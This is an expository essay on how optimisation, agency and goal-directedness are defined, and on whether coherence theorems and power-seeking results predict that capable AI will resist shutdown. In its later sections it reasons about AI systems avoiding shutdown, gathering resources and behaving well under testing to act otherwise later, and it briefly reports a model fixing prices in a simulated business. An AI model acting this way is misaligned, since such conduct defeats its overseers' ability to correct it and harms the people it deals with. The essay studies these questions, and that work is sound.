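The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out how its parts will move under the laws of nature. From the intentional stance, one ignores the parts, treats the thing as a rational agent, and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to a thing is justified when it helps predict the thing's behaviour. People usually find the physical stance more helpful for planets and the intentional stance more helpful for animals.

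The message-length test in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* measures this usefulness. An observer sends a colleague a record of events and may begin by stating the system's goal and how powerful the system is. This statement makes the message longer, so it is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length.

A chess program passes this test. Suppose it plays 100 games against amateurs and wins them all. If a colleague considers a win, draw and loss equally likely, each result takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to report, or 158 bits for all 100. Suppose it takes 40 bits to say that the program plays to win and is far stronger than its opponents. If the colleague then expects a win 98% of the time, each win takes only 0.03 bits, and the whole message shrinks to about 43 bits. Saying only that the program's games end in wins would make the message even shorter, so the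 goal is useful only if it also predicts other things, such as how the program will play from an unfamiliar position.

A billiards shot does not count as optimisation, because attributing a goal to the table neither shortens the description of the result nor helps predict the next shot. If sixteen balls can each stop in any of 1,024 places, recording where they stopped takes 160 bits, and stating that the table "wanted" exactly that arrangement also takes 160 bits. A utility function that rewards only what the system did fails for the same reason, because specifying it requires a full description of what the system did.

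A commenter on the post noted that people could still explain any behaviour by some set of preferences unless they first narrowed down which preferences were likely. Yudkowsky replied that the preferences we attribute to a system must imply, before the outcomes happen, that some would be more surprising than others. He added that most things we call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations, so we have time to check whether we attributed the right ones.

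An observer with the program's code and a fast enough computer can calculate every move, so the goal no longer improves the predictions and the program fails the test. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan objects in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a program which optimises does not stop doing so when someone reads its code. A defender of the test can answer that the goal still makes prediction take much less computation. But then whether the program counts as an optimiser depends on how much computing power the observer has, which is odd for a fact about the program.

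### A mouse, a rock and a thermostat

Later work made the predictive test more precise. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare two forecasts of a system's choices. One comes from a model that pursues a given goal with some level of competence, β, and is otherwise as random as possible. The other gives each of the n options an equal chance. For a single choice, the score is

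score = max over β of the average of [log₂ P(choice | goal, β) − log₂(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and turns towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based forecast also gives 80%. Its average loss is 0.72 bits a turn, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1 bit. So does a mouse that always turns away, because reversing the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. A mouse that turns at random scores 0.

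MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality objection by letting the observer choose only goals that concern the results of actions, not the actions themselves. If goals could concern the actions, every system without randomness would get the maximum score. They therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces. A low score does not show that a system has no goal, because the system may be strongly pursuing a result that the observer did not think to measure.

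Another problem is that a thing can do a job perfectly by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The example is a criticism of *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which uses Bayes' rule to compare describing a system as a "device" that maps inputs to outputs with describing it as an "agent" that optimises some function. This method considers only what the system actually does, so it may mistake the rock for an agent. *Discovering Agents* instead asks whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

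By this test, a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Likewise, when a network is trained by reward and its parameters are then fixed, the training process generally counts as an agent and the finished network does not. It is less clear whether current language models count, because they can adjust their behaviour when told that the rules have changed, without any change to their parameters.

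### Valleys and disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system in physical terms, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so even if disturbed along the way. An observer can apply this definition without attributing beliefs or desires to the system.

| System | Target states | Recovers from | Does not recover from |
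|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | The ball at the bottom | A push to another part of the valley | Someone reshaping the ball into a cube |
| Program finding √2 | The estimate in memory equals √2 | Someone overwriting the estimate | Someone scrambling the code |
| Tree in a sealed plot | A fully grown tree | The loss of leaves, or a cut through the trunk | Fire that leaves only ash |
| People building a house | A house that matches the plan | Someone removing walls overnight | The loss of the builders or the materials |

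The program looks for a number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x to get the next estimate. If x starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates climb towards 1.41421. If someone pauses the program and changes the estimate to 3, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back towards 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

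Flint's essay allows any starting number, but the basin is smaller than that. Every start between 0 and about 15.8 leads to √2. A start of −1 leads to −√2, a start of 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero, and from 100 the steps overshoot by more each time. This fits the definition well enough, since every basin has an edge. A ball placed outside the valley rolls somewhere else, and Flint says that a system pushed beyond the edge of its basin "dies".

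The definition avoids the triviality objection because it requires a system to reach the same targets from many starting points. Billiard balls always stop somewhere, but they are not an optimising system, because moving one during the shot changes where they stop. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit if pushed out of the old one. Yudkowsky's measure, by contrast, depends on how improbable the final result was, not on whether the system would have recovered from a disturbance.

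Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A robot programmed to move a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so the system is more robust with the robot than without it. The system is also more fragile in a new way, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it. Another small change might make the robot carry the ball uphill instead, and Flint calls this capacity to be redirected retargetability. The ball alone lacks it, and a tree has little of it, because changing the shape of the tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells.

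A reviewer commenting below the essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside the basin after a disturbance will still reach the target. Without that condition, Flint's definition is close to the standard idea of an attractor in the mathematics of changing systems, as Flint acknowledges. The reviewer is right about the logic, but thinking about disturbances is still a practical way to find out how large a basin is.

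### Which part does the optimising

Flint's definition applies to a whole system, including whatever is being improved. It is easy to separate a robot from the vase it moves, but nobody can separate a tree into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection produced the seed, but it is not present in the sealed plot and does not drive this particular tree's growth. The tree's DNA can't be the optimising part on its own either, because it does nothing without the cells' machinery and the water and sugar that the rest of the tree supplies.

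Flint concludes that the question of which part of a system is the optimiser often has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is "doing" the orbiting. Flint therefore asks only whether the whole is an optimising system.

This avoids much confusion about trees, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide which component of a machine to inspect or switch off. Kenton and colleagues similarly complain that the proposal leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. Flint would presumably reply that the division exists in some systems and not in others, and that the essay treats its clarity as something to measure. That seems right for a robot and a vase, but it is harder to apply to a company in which people and AI models share the work.

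### Bottle caps, livers and disorder

Filan uses his two best-known cases to test the simple definition that a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. Yudkowsky's measure uses the same kind of comparison.

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, so the simple definition counts it as an optimiser. Filan, who credits the example to the AI researcher Abram Demski, says the cap is just a rigid object. People who wanted the water to stay in did the optimising when they designed it. Something can therefore be a product of optimisation without being an optimiser. Yudkowsky's message-length test excludes the cap because "a rigid disc of this shape" is a shorter description than one that mentions goals. Flint's definition excludes it too. The water starts inside the bottle and stays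 there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out does not return. One commenter imagined a superintelligent cap with arms and a small factory, determined to stay on its bottle. It would count as an optimiser because it would stay on in many circumstances, including hostile ones, where an ordinary cap would fail.

The liver is harder to exclude. Without a working liver its owner would die and earn nothing, so the owner's bank balance is much higher than if the liver were absent or behaved at random. The liver is also too complicated for a short mechanical description, which weakens the reply that worked for the cap. Yet it seems wrong to say the liver is optimising the bank balance. Filan thinks we should say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion. A commenter suggested attributing to a part only its most direct effects, so that the liver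 serves its owner's health, and the income follows from the health. Flint rejects the question, because a person earning money is an optimising system in which the liver is necessary but not "the part that does it". So a large contribution to a result is weak evidence that the contributor is aiming at it.

The simple definition also excludes systems that it should include. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a kind of case that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. Suppose a skilled pilot lands a plane while an equally skilled co-pilot is ready to take over. The plane would have landed just as safely without the pilot, so the simple definition does not count the pilot as an optimiser.

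Flint does not count the universe as an optimiser with disorder as its target, even though almost anything left alone for long enough decays, whatever state it started in. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are disordered, so the target is too large and contains almost the whole basin. If 99.9% of arrangements are disordered, reaching one of them scores only 0.0014 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Death is similar, because far more arrangements of an animal's atoms are dead than alive.

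The same fact limits every example in the table. If the builders and their house were sealed in a chamber, the chamber would eventually contain only a uniform gas. Flint suggests either supplying power from outside or asking only what the system does up to a certain time.

### Trying many options or steering one course

Demski thinks the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of activity, which *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) calls selection and control. A selection process tries many options, receives a score for each, and then outputs one. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, does this by repeatedly modifying a candidate solution. Failed attempts waste time but do no other harm. A control process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can correct its path as it flies, but it cannot go back and try another, and each turn affects which turns remain possible.

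This explains some of the trouble with Yudkowsky's default distribution. A selection process has explicit options, so anyone can compare the one it selected with a random one. A missile has no explicit options, so to say how small its target was, an observer has to imagine other flights it might have made, and different observers may reasonably imagine different ones.

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program controls the game, since it cannot take back a move, but it selects each move by comparing thousands of simulated continuations. A route planner selects a route on its map, while the driver controls a car on the road. If the map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the journey can fail even when the planner has selected the best route on the map. Demski thinks people who confuse selection with control often confuse a model of the world with the world.

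Demski was responding to a definition that reserves the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally through options and score them against an objective represented within the system. The definition excludes bottle caps, but also plants, thermostats and perhaps guided missiles, which may steer by fixed formulas. Demski doesn't call it wrong, but warns that a powerful controller could do serious harm without searching. That harm would be less likely to come from deliberate plotting, since making an explicit plan normally involves some search.

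The boundary between selection and control is blurry. A gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown but fixed odds faces a problem with features of both. Past choices do not affect later options, as in selection, but every pull costs money, as in control. Good search algorithms also have to decide which option to test next, and since each test uses computing time that they cannot recover, this is a control problem within the search. Demski tried several ways of drawing the line, found counterexamples to them, and suggested that selection and control may be better seen as two ways of analysing a system than as two kinds of system.

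### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

No formal definition is generally accepted. Filan wanted one that people could check by reading a program's code, without running a possibly dangerous system. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases. It accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is optimising and reserves the term "agents" for the more interesting systems. Its companion page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, adds that an ordering of states is enough to tell whether a system is improving, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires probabilities or utilities as well.

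*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished proposal, rejects Flint's definition as far too lenient because it admits the ball. It would build on constraints that keep even the worst state a system might reach above some standard for a chosen time. However, a tight bottle cap is a very good constraint of this kind. To exclude it, the author plans to add a second level, in which some constraints act on others, but has not yet worked that level out.

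*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, from December 2025, starts from the physical constraint that an agent can make one part of the world more orderly only if total disorder does not fall. The agent can meet this constraint by releasing waste heat into the surroundings, for example. A full account of an optimising system therefore has to include where the disorder goes.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the most sceptical recent argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer. For example, an observer can count a person's stick as inside or outside the person's boundary, and could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. Whether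 a system is an agent therefore depends on a set of such choices, which they call a reference frame.

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable. Speed does, and physicists measure it without difficulty once they have named the frame. They also have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of their frames, and the principles for choosing between them, to future work. Until someone supplies these, two observers who disagree about a thermostat may have no way to settle the matter.

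Others think we shouldn't start from the observer's point of view. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency only from behaviour is circular, since behaviour then becomes the mark of agency, and recommends studying the mechanisms that produce it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) had already proposed testing whether a system's changing internal states are consistent with beliefs that it updates and a goal that it pursues optimally.

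*A Matter of Time* (2026) grounds goals in survival. A living thing can fall apart, so some events preserve it and others destroy it, and its most basic goal is to keep itself going. Nobody has to assign this goal from outside, which answers the triviality objection for organisms. But on this account a chess program's goal belongs to its designer, however well the program plays. The account may be right about where goals first came from, but it does little to help predict the behaviour of a machine that pursues an assigned goal very competently.

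### What intelligence adds

Most of these proposals admit things that nobody considers intelligent, so even a perfect definition of optimisation would not define intelligence. The reviewer of Flint's essay suggests that learning is also needed: "agency = optimization + learning". Unlike a ball, which reaches the bottom of the one valley it is in, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which of them it is in, so it has to find out. The reviewer sees the same requirement in Legg and Hutter's range of environments and in Yudkowsky's word "cross-domain".

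The reviewer also has a practical reason for adding learning. If optimisation alone were the danger, bacteria that spread infection and a climate that warms itself would belong to the same problem as AI, although they need quite different remedies. Flint's essay places optimising systems between AI services and goal-directed agents, but its example of one that is not an agent is a tree. The reviewer asks for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, and doubts that such systems form a separate class.

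Requiring learning excludes the ball, and probably the square-root program, which can find only the one number its code specifies. That requirement leaves open how much learning is enough and whether the system must still be learning. Flint gives a face-recognition network as an example of an AI system that is not an optimising system. It takes in a picture, gives an answer and stops, with no target that it returns to after a disturbance. The network learned its skill during training, and Drexler would call it intelligent. On Flint's definition, then, optimisation is not enough for intelligence, and may not be necessary once a system has been trained.

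## Whether competence pushes a system towards maximising

A face-recognition network can be skilled without pursuing any goal. But perhaps only limited systems can be like this, and a competent enough machine would have to behave as though it were maximising some utility function. Much of the reasoning about powerful AI depends on this second claim. If every sufficiently capable machine maximises expected utility, people can work out some of its behaviour before it is built. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah complained in 2019 that writers on AI risk often assume such a machine would maximise a utility function over the long-term future. They seldom state the assumption, which makes it hard to question.

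People who argue that competence pushes a system towards maximising usually start from a theorem about choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of reaching the station in 18 minutes and a 10% chance of taking 40. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem uses four conditions, called axioms.

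| Axiom | What it requires | A pattern it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Ranking a life in music neither above, below nor level with a life in medicine |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring a rug to a clock, a clock to a painting and a painting to a rug |
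| Independence | If X is better than Y, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of Z | Preferring tea to coffee, but a coin flip between coffee and water to one between tea and water |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y, and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Refusing any risk to a child, however small, for any amount of money |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if someone could assign numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These numbers are the agent's utilities.

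An agent's choices between gambles determine its utilities. In the route-planner example, let the 18-minute trip on the open ring road have a utility of 1 and the 40-minute trip when it is closed a utility of 0. The town road, which always takes 22 minutes, has a utility somewhere between. Its exact value depends on the risk of closure at which the driver would be equally happy with either road. For a driver who minds every extra minute equally, that risk is 18.2%, because both roads then average 22 minutes. The ring road then offers an 81.8% chance of the best outcome, so the town road has a utility of 0.818. A driver with a train to catch might accept only a 5% risk, which would give the town road a utility of 0.95.

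The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates any of this, and it places no limit on which outcomes the agent likes. It also gives no reason to obey the axioms. Elliott Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem does not mention losing money or any other penalty for breaking them. Anyone who expects advanced AI to satisfy the axioms therefore needs a separate argument.

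### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers a clock to a painting, a rug to a clock and a painting to a rug, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with the painting and $100. A trader sells it the clock, then the rug, then the painting, taking the previous item in exchange each time. After one round the agent has its painting back and $97, and after 33 rounds it has the painting and $1.

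Harris's *Summary*, which describes a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, gives a shorter version. An agent that would pay $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and another $1 to swap back, loses $2 in two trades.

An agent that knows which three offers are coming can escape the simple pump. It foresees that once it has the rug, it will pay to get the painting back, so accepting the rug means ending up with the painting, which it likes less than the clock. It therefore buys the clock and stops, having paid $1 for something it prefers. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes more elaborate pumps, meant to work on agents that know every offer in advance.

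Coherence is the property of choices that fit together as the pursuit of one utility function, and arguments that use money pumps to predict it are called coherence arguments. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular among academics. The coherence argument answers that any other way of choosing wastes things the AI values. Put in steps, it runs as follows:

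1. An agent that does not act as if maximising expected utility is liable to end up with less of what it values than it could have had, and with nothing to compensate.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not let this happen.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if maximising expected utility.

Writers often add that such an AI will visibly pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off. Critics have attacked both the argument and this added claim.

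### Coherent behaviour without a goal

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts for the sake of argument that a powerful AI would look like a maximiser, but argues that little follows because, as in the triviality objection, every policy maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches according to a fixed list of random numbers perfectly maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches, so nobody can make it lose anything by that function's standards. Yet it would do nothing to stop someone switching it off.

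Shah adds that most of the axioms are about probabilities. If the agent always knows exactly what its actions will lead to, the axioms require only that its preferences be transitive. Whichever whole course of events the agent is seen to choose, an observer can always construct a transitive ranking that puts it first.

Shah's objection is limited to arguments that infer goals from intelligence alone. Shah treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed machines separately.

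Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on ones an observer could invent for it. An observer could describe the agent with the painting as a perfect maximiser of trips round the circle, but the agent wanted to keep its money and has lost $99. It therefore has a reason to put its preferences in order, and agents that do so will bring about particular outcomes more consistently. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants Shah's logical point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but still expects some pressure towards coherence.

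A related reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses that a system worth modelling as a maximiser will also seem goal-directed. The twitching robot is not worth modelling this way, because its utility function just restates the list of its twitches.

Other defenders point to training. Developers who train a system by reward usually score what it brings about, so training removes a policy that wastes effort going in circles, even if some odd utility function favours doing so. This seems right, and it is the best of the replies, but it changes the argument. The axioms don't imply that an agent cares about results. That premise now comes from the developers' decision to score results, and it could be false of a system trained in some other way. It also matters which results they score, since a system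 scored on whether its code passes a test has been selected for passing tests, which is very different from caring about the state of the world in ten years.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the claim that only maximisers can avoid these losses, and his objection concerns the completeness axiom. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, or because it has what he calls a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same utility, and the dollar would then make the egg preferable.

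Such an agent looks easy to exploit. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may trade them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, the agent will not take the egg without it, so it keeps the album. This policy blocks every money pump that targets gaps. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. If the agent lacks such knowledge and suffers a loss,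 Thornley attributes the loss to that ignorance, not to the gaps.

None of the theorems people usually cite rules out such an agent. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, which constrains beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

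Some defenders reply that they have always used "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent which avoids a certain kind of self-inflicted loss will have a certain kind of consistency in its choices. This is a fair point about terminology, but it doesn't show that every agent which avoids losses is a maximiser.

A more substantial reply treats an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to a trade. *Why Not Subagents?* takes up the suggestion that the members would make contracts with each other until the committee behaved like a single maximiser. The egg and the album can show why. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two situations the agent will face:

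- Heads: it has the egg alone and may swap it for the album.
- Tails: it has the album and may swap it for the egg with a dollar.

The agent has no preference for either swap, so it may keep what it has, which is the egg alone half the time and the album half the time. If it commits itself to both swaps before the toss, it gets the album half the time and the egg with a dollar half the time. Committing adds a 50% chance of a dollar and leaves its chances of getting the egg and the album unchanged. An agent that keeps this commitment acts as if it ranked the egg with a dollar above the album, and the album above the egg alone, so the gaps in its preferences no longer show in its behaviour.

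Thornley called this a "cool result" in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, but denied that it rescues the traditional argument. On Thornley's reading, it shows how a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by committing it to trades in advance, but not that an agent must act like a maximiser to avoid a needless loss. That seems correct, though the result still matters in practice because AI systems have designers who try to improve their average performance.

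Training may also fill gaps because of how the data is collected. Developers often train AI on people's choices between two answers, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people usually have to pick one even when they find the two incomparable. A system trained on these choices is given no examples of gaps, but it could still have them, because an arbitrary choice between the egg and the album would look the same in the data as a real preference.

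### How much a capable system would pay for coherence

Bales questions whether capable systems would avoid exploitation. Harris reports Bales's example of companies, which survive fierce competition even though many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing between a factory, a shop and a website. The first ranks them factory, shop, website; the second shop, website, factory; and the third website, factory, shop. Each director is consistent, yet the board prefers the factory to the shop, the shop to the website and the website to the factory, by two votes to one each time. A trader could in principle take money from this company by offering it those choices in the right order and charging for each, but hardly anyone is in a position to do that.

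The example shows that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it sounds. A system gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will offer, and it can still lose a fortune to someone who knows more about the stock market. Full immunity would also require checking that the system's choices are consistent across every possible situation, which takes more computation than any real system could carry out.

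Bales also points out that violating the continuity axiom doesn't lead to a guaranteed loss. Someone who refuses any risk to a child may pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, and another cent to remove a smaller one. That may be odd, but each cent buys something they value. So an AI could avoid every guaranteed loss without being a maximiser.

The remaining claim is that systems will probably come closer to maximising where inconsistency is likely to harm them, for example in dealings with people who are trying to exploit them. This is plausible and much weaker than the original conclusion. It also predicts little by itself, because a maximiser's behaviour depends on its utility function, and one has to study how the system was trained to know what that function is. Bales wonders whether knowledge of the training would then be enough to predict the system's behaviour, with expected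 utility theory adding nothing.

### Means that suit most ends

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would benefit from many of the same things, among them survival, resources and greater ability. If this is right, we might predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal. The idea comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and from Bostrom's 2012 paper on the orthogonality thesis. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It has no interest in money for its own sake, but could use it to hire research assistants or buy computers to search for proofs.

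The thesis allows exceptions, since a system whose goal is to do nothing has no use for money. Each item on the list also needs its own defence. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI may treat self-improvement as a risk, because it might be unable to control its improved successor's goals. They also report Ben Goertzel's observation that safety depends on the goals AI systems actually acquire, and these may not resemble a random sample of possible goals. The thesis and the risk argument built on it also assume that the system has goals. Drexler accepts the thesis only for systems with final goals about the future.

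Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap in Bostrom's formulation between the claim that certain things would help many agents and the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. But agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a forecast of catastrophe, one would also have to show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that people permanently lost control of their future.

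This objection works against anyone who thinks the usefulness of power is enough to predict a takeover. It works less well if the system has a single goal and nothing to weigh against it, like Bostrom's sand-counting AI. The thesis does not address how many goals a trained system has or how much weight each carries, which depends on its training.

### A theorem about staying switched on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give part of the thesis a mathematical basis. Thorstad presents a simplified version of their result, and an even smaller case shows how it works.

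A robot can shut down for good or enter a library. From the library, it can stay for good or move to a workshop and stay there. The robot is patient, so the reward where it ends up matters far more than any reward along the way. Shutdown, the library and the workshop carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so there are six possible assignments.

| Reward for being off | Reward for the library | Reward for the workshop | Best first move |
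|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. With ten rooms instead of two, each with a different reward, it would be best in ten out of every eleven cases, because being off would have the highest reward in only one out of every eleven.

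Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given place as, roughly, the average reward it could earn from there if it acted optimally under each possible assignment of rewards. A robot that is off averages 2. A robot in the library can choose the better of two rewards, which is 3 in four of the six assignments and 2 in the other two, so it averages 2.67. Staying on therefore gives the robot more power.

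The general theorem applies whenever an agent chooses between two regions that it can reach only by making that choice. If the possible futures in one region include a relabelled copy of those in the other, at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the first region as favour the second. This holds whatever the initial rewards and however much the agent discounts later ones.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally, in a finite world, for a reward that depends only on the state it is in. The theorem does not describe how an agent acquires its reward. "Most" means most reassignments of the reward, with each counted equally, so it is not the probability that a trained system would have such a reward. Forecasting from the theorem requires weights for goals, just as Legg and Hutter needed weights for their environments.

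### What the theorem can predict

Turner and colleagues conjectured from their results that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown differs from disempowering humanity. In the theorem, power means only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that ability to save whales. An agent that wants to keep its options open might even have a reason to leave people in control of their affairs, since fewer independent agents would mean fewer ways to interact with them.

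Thorstad also shows that counting states can produce the opposite result. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep. With ten dream states and the example's two rooms, Dreamland would contain the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve. If such counts predict behaviour, designers can make machines harmless by offering them Dreamland. If instead a sensible machine would treat the sheep-counting states as much alike, and so value all of Dreamland about as much as being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, both in Dreamland and elsewhere.

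The same problem arises without Dreamland. A robot with the rewards in the table's first row, where being off is worth 3, shuts down because it acts on the rewards it has, even though most reassignments of those rewards favour staying on. Thorstad compares the robot to a person who could help an old woman across the street or rob her. The values that the person places on helping and robbing could be swapped, and if blackmail and murder are added to the options, most of the possible swaps favour crime. That doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime, because their upbringing did not give them values at random.

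A defender can answer that the theorem is meant for cases where nobody knows what goal training has produced. If developers cannot tell which row of the table their robot is in, four out of six is at least a starting point. Later theorems, including one about trained agents that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published in 2023, are meant to match real training more closely. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms to apply to them too.

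Which side is right depends on how tightly training controls a system's goals, and Thorstad's evidence on this is weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered no and gave good moral reasons. But a model can give good answers about ethics in conversation and act differently in a long task, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it fixed prices in a simulated business. So Thorstad's argument shows that the count cannot support a forecast of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that machines will let people switch them off.

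### Competence requires a model of the world

Another theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), shows that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This implies that even a general agent trained directly to act would learn such a model, because its policy would contain all the information needed to simulate the environment. Some researchers had hoped that this kind of training would avoid the difficulty of learning one.

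The proof also provides methods for extracting the model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. Someone offers it two goals for its next ten pushes, "the door opens more than six times" or "the door opens six times or fewer". A competent robot picks the first, which has a 65% chance of success. If the dividing line moves from six to seven, the robot should pick "seven times or fewer", which has a 62% chance. An observer can work out from this switch that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, even if the robot never states a probability or represents one explicitly. With 100 pushes, the same method gives a range of about 69.4% to 70.4%.

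A robot's choices therefore reveal more when its goals are long, and less when it often chooses wrongly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

This bears on the claim that intelligence requires prediction, because an agent cannot be good at steering towards many different results while knowing nothing about how its world works. However, Richens and colleagues do not show that the agent has goals of its own. In the example, the observer supplies every goal and the robot drops each one when the next arrives. The theorem also does not show that the agent plans by searching through its model. The hub-label route planner hardly searches and has no destination of its own, yet anyone could reconstruct a working map from the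 travel times it gives between neighbouring junctions.

### Predictions that need a lasting goal

These arguments support different predictions about powerful systems. Some of these predictions require only that a system be good at achieving the goals people assign it, while others require it to have a goal that it keeps even when it has no task.

| Prediction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Its choices reveal an accurate model of its surroundings | It is competent at many assigned goals |
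| It finds ways round obstacles during a task | It is competent at that task |
| It gathers money or computing power that would help with the task | The task is open-ended enough for these to help, and nothing in the objective counts against taking them |
| It resists being switched off during a task | It knows that it could be switched off, can do something about it, and puts finishing above obeying |
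| It stores up resources for after the task | It has a goal that outlasts the task |
| It resists having its goals changed between tasks | It has a goal that outlasts the task and sees that the change would frustrate it |
| It behaves well while people are testing it so that it can do something else later | It has a goal that outlasts the test and conflicts with what the testers want |

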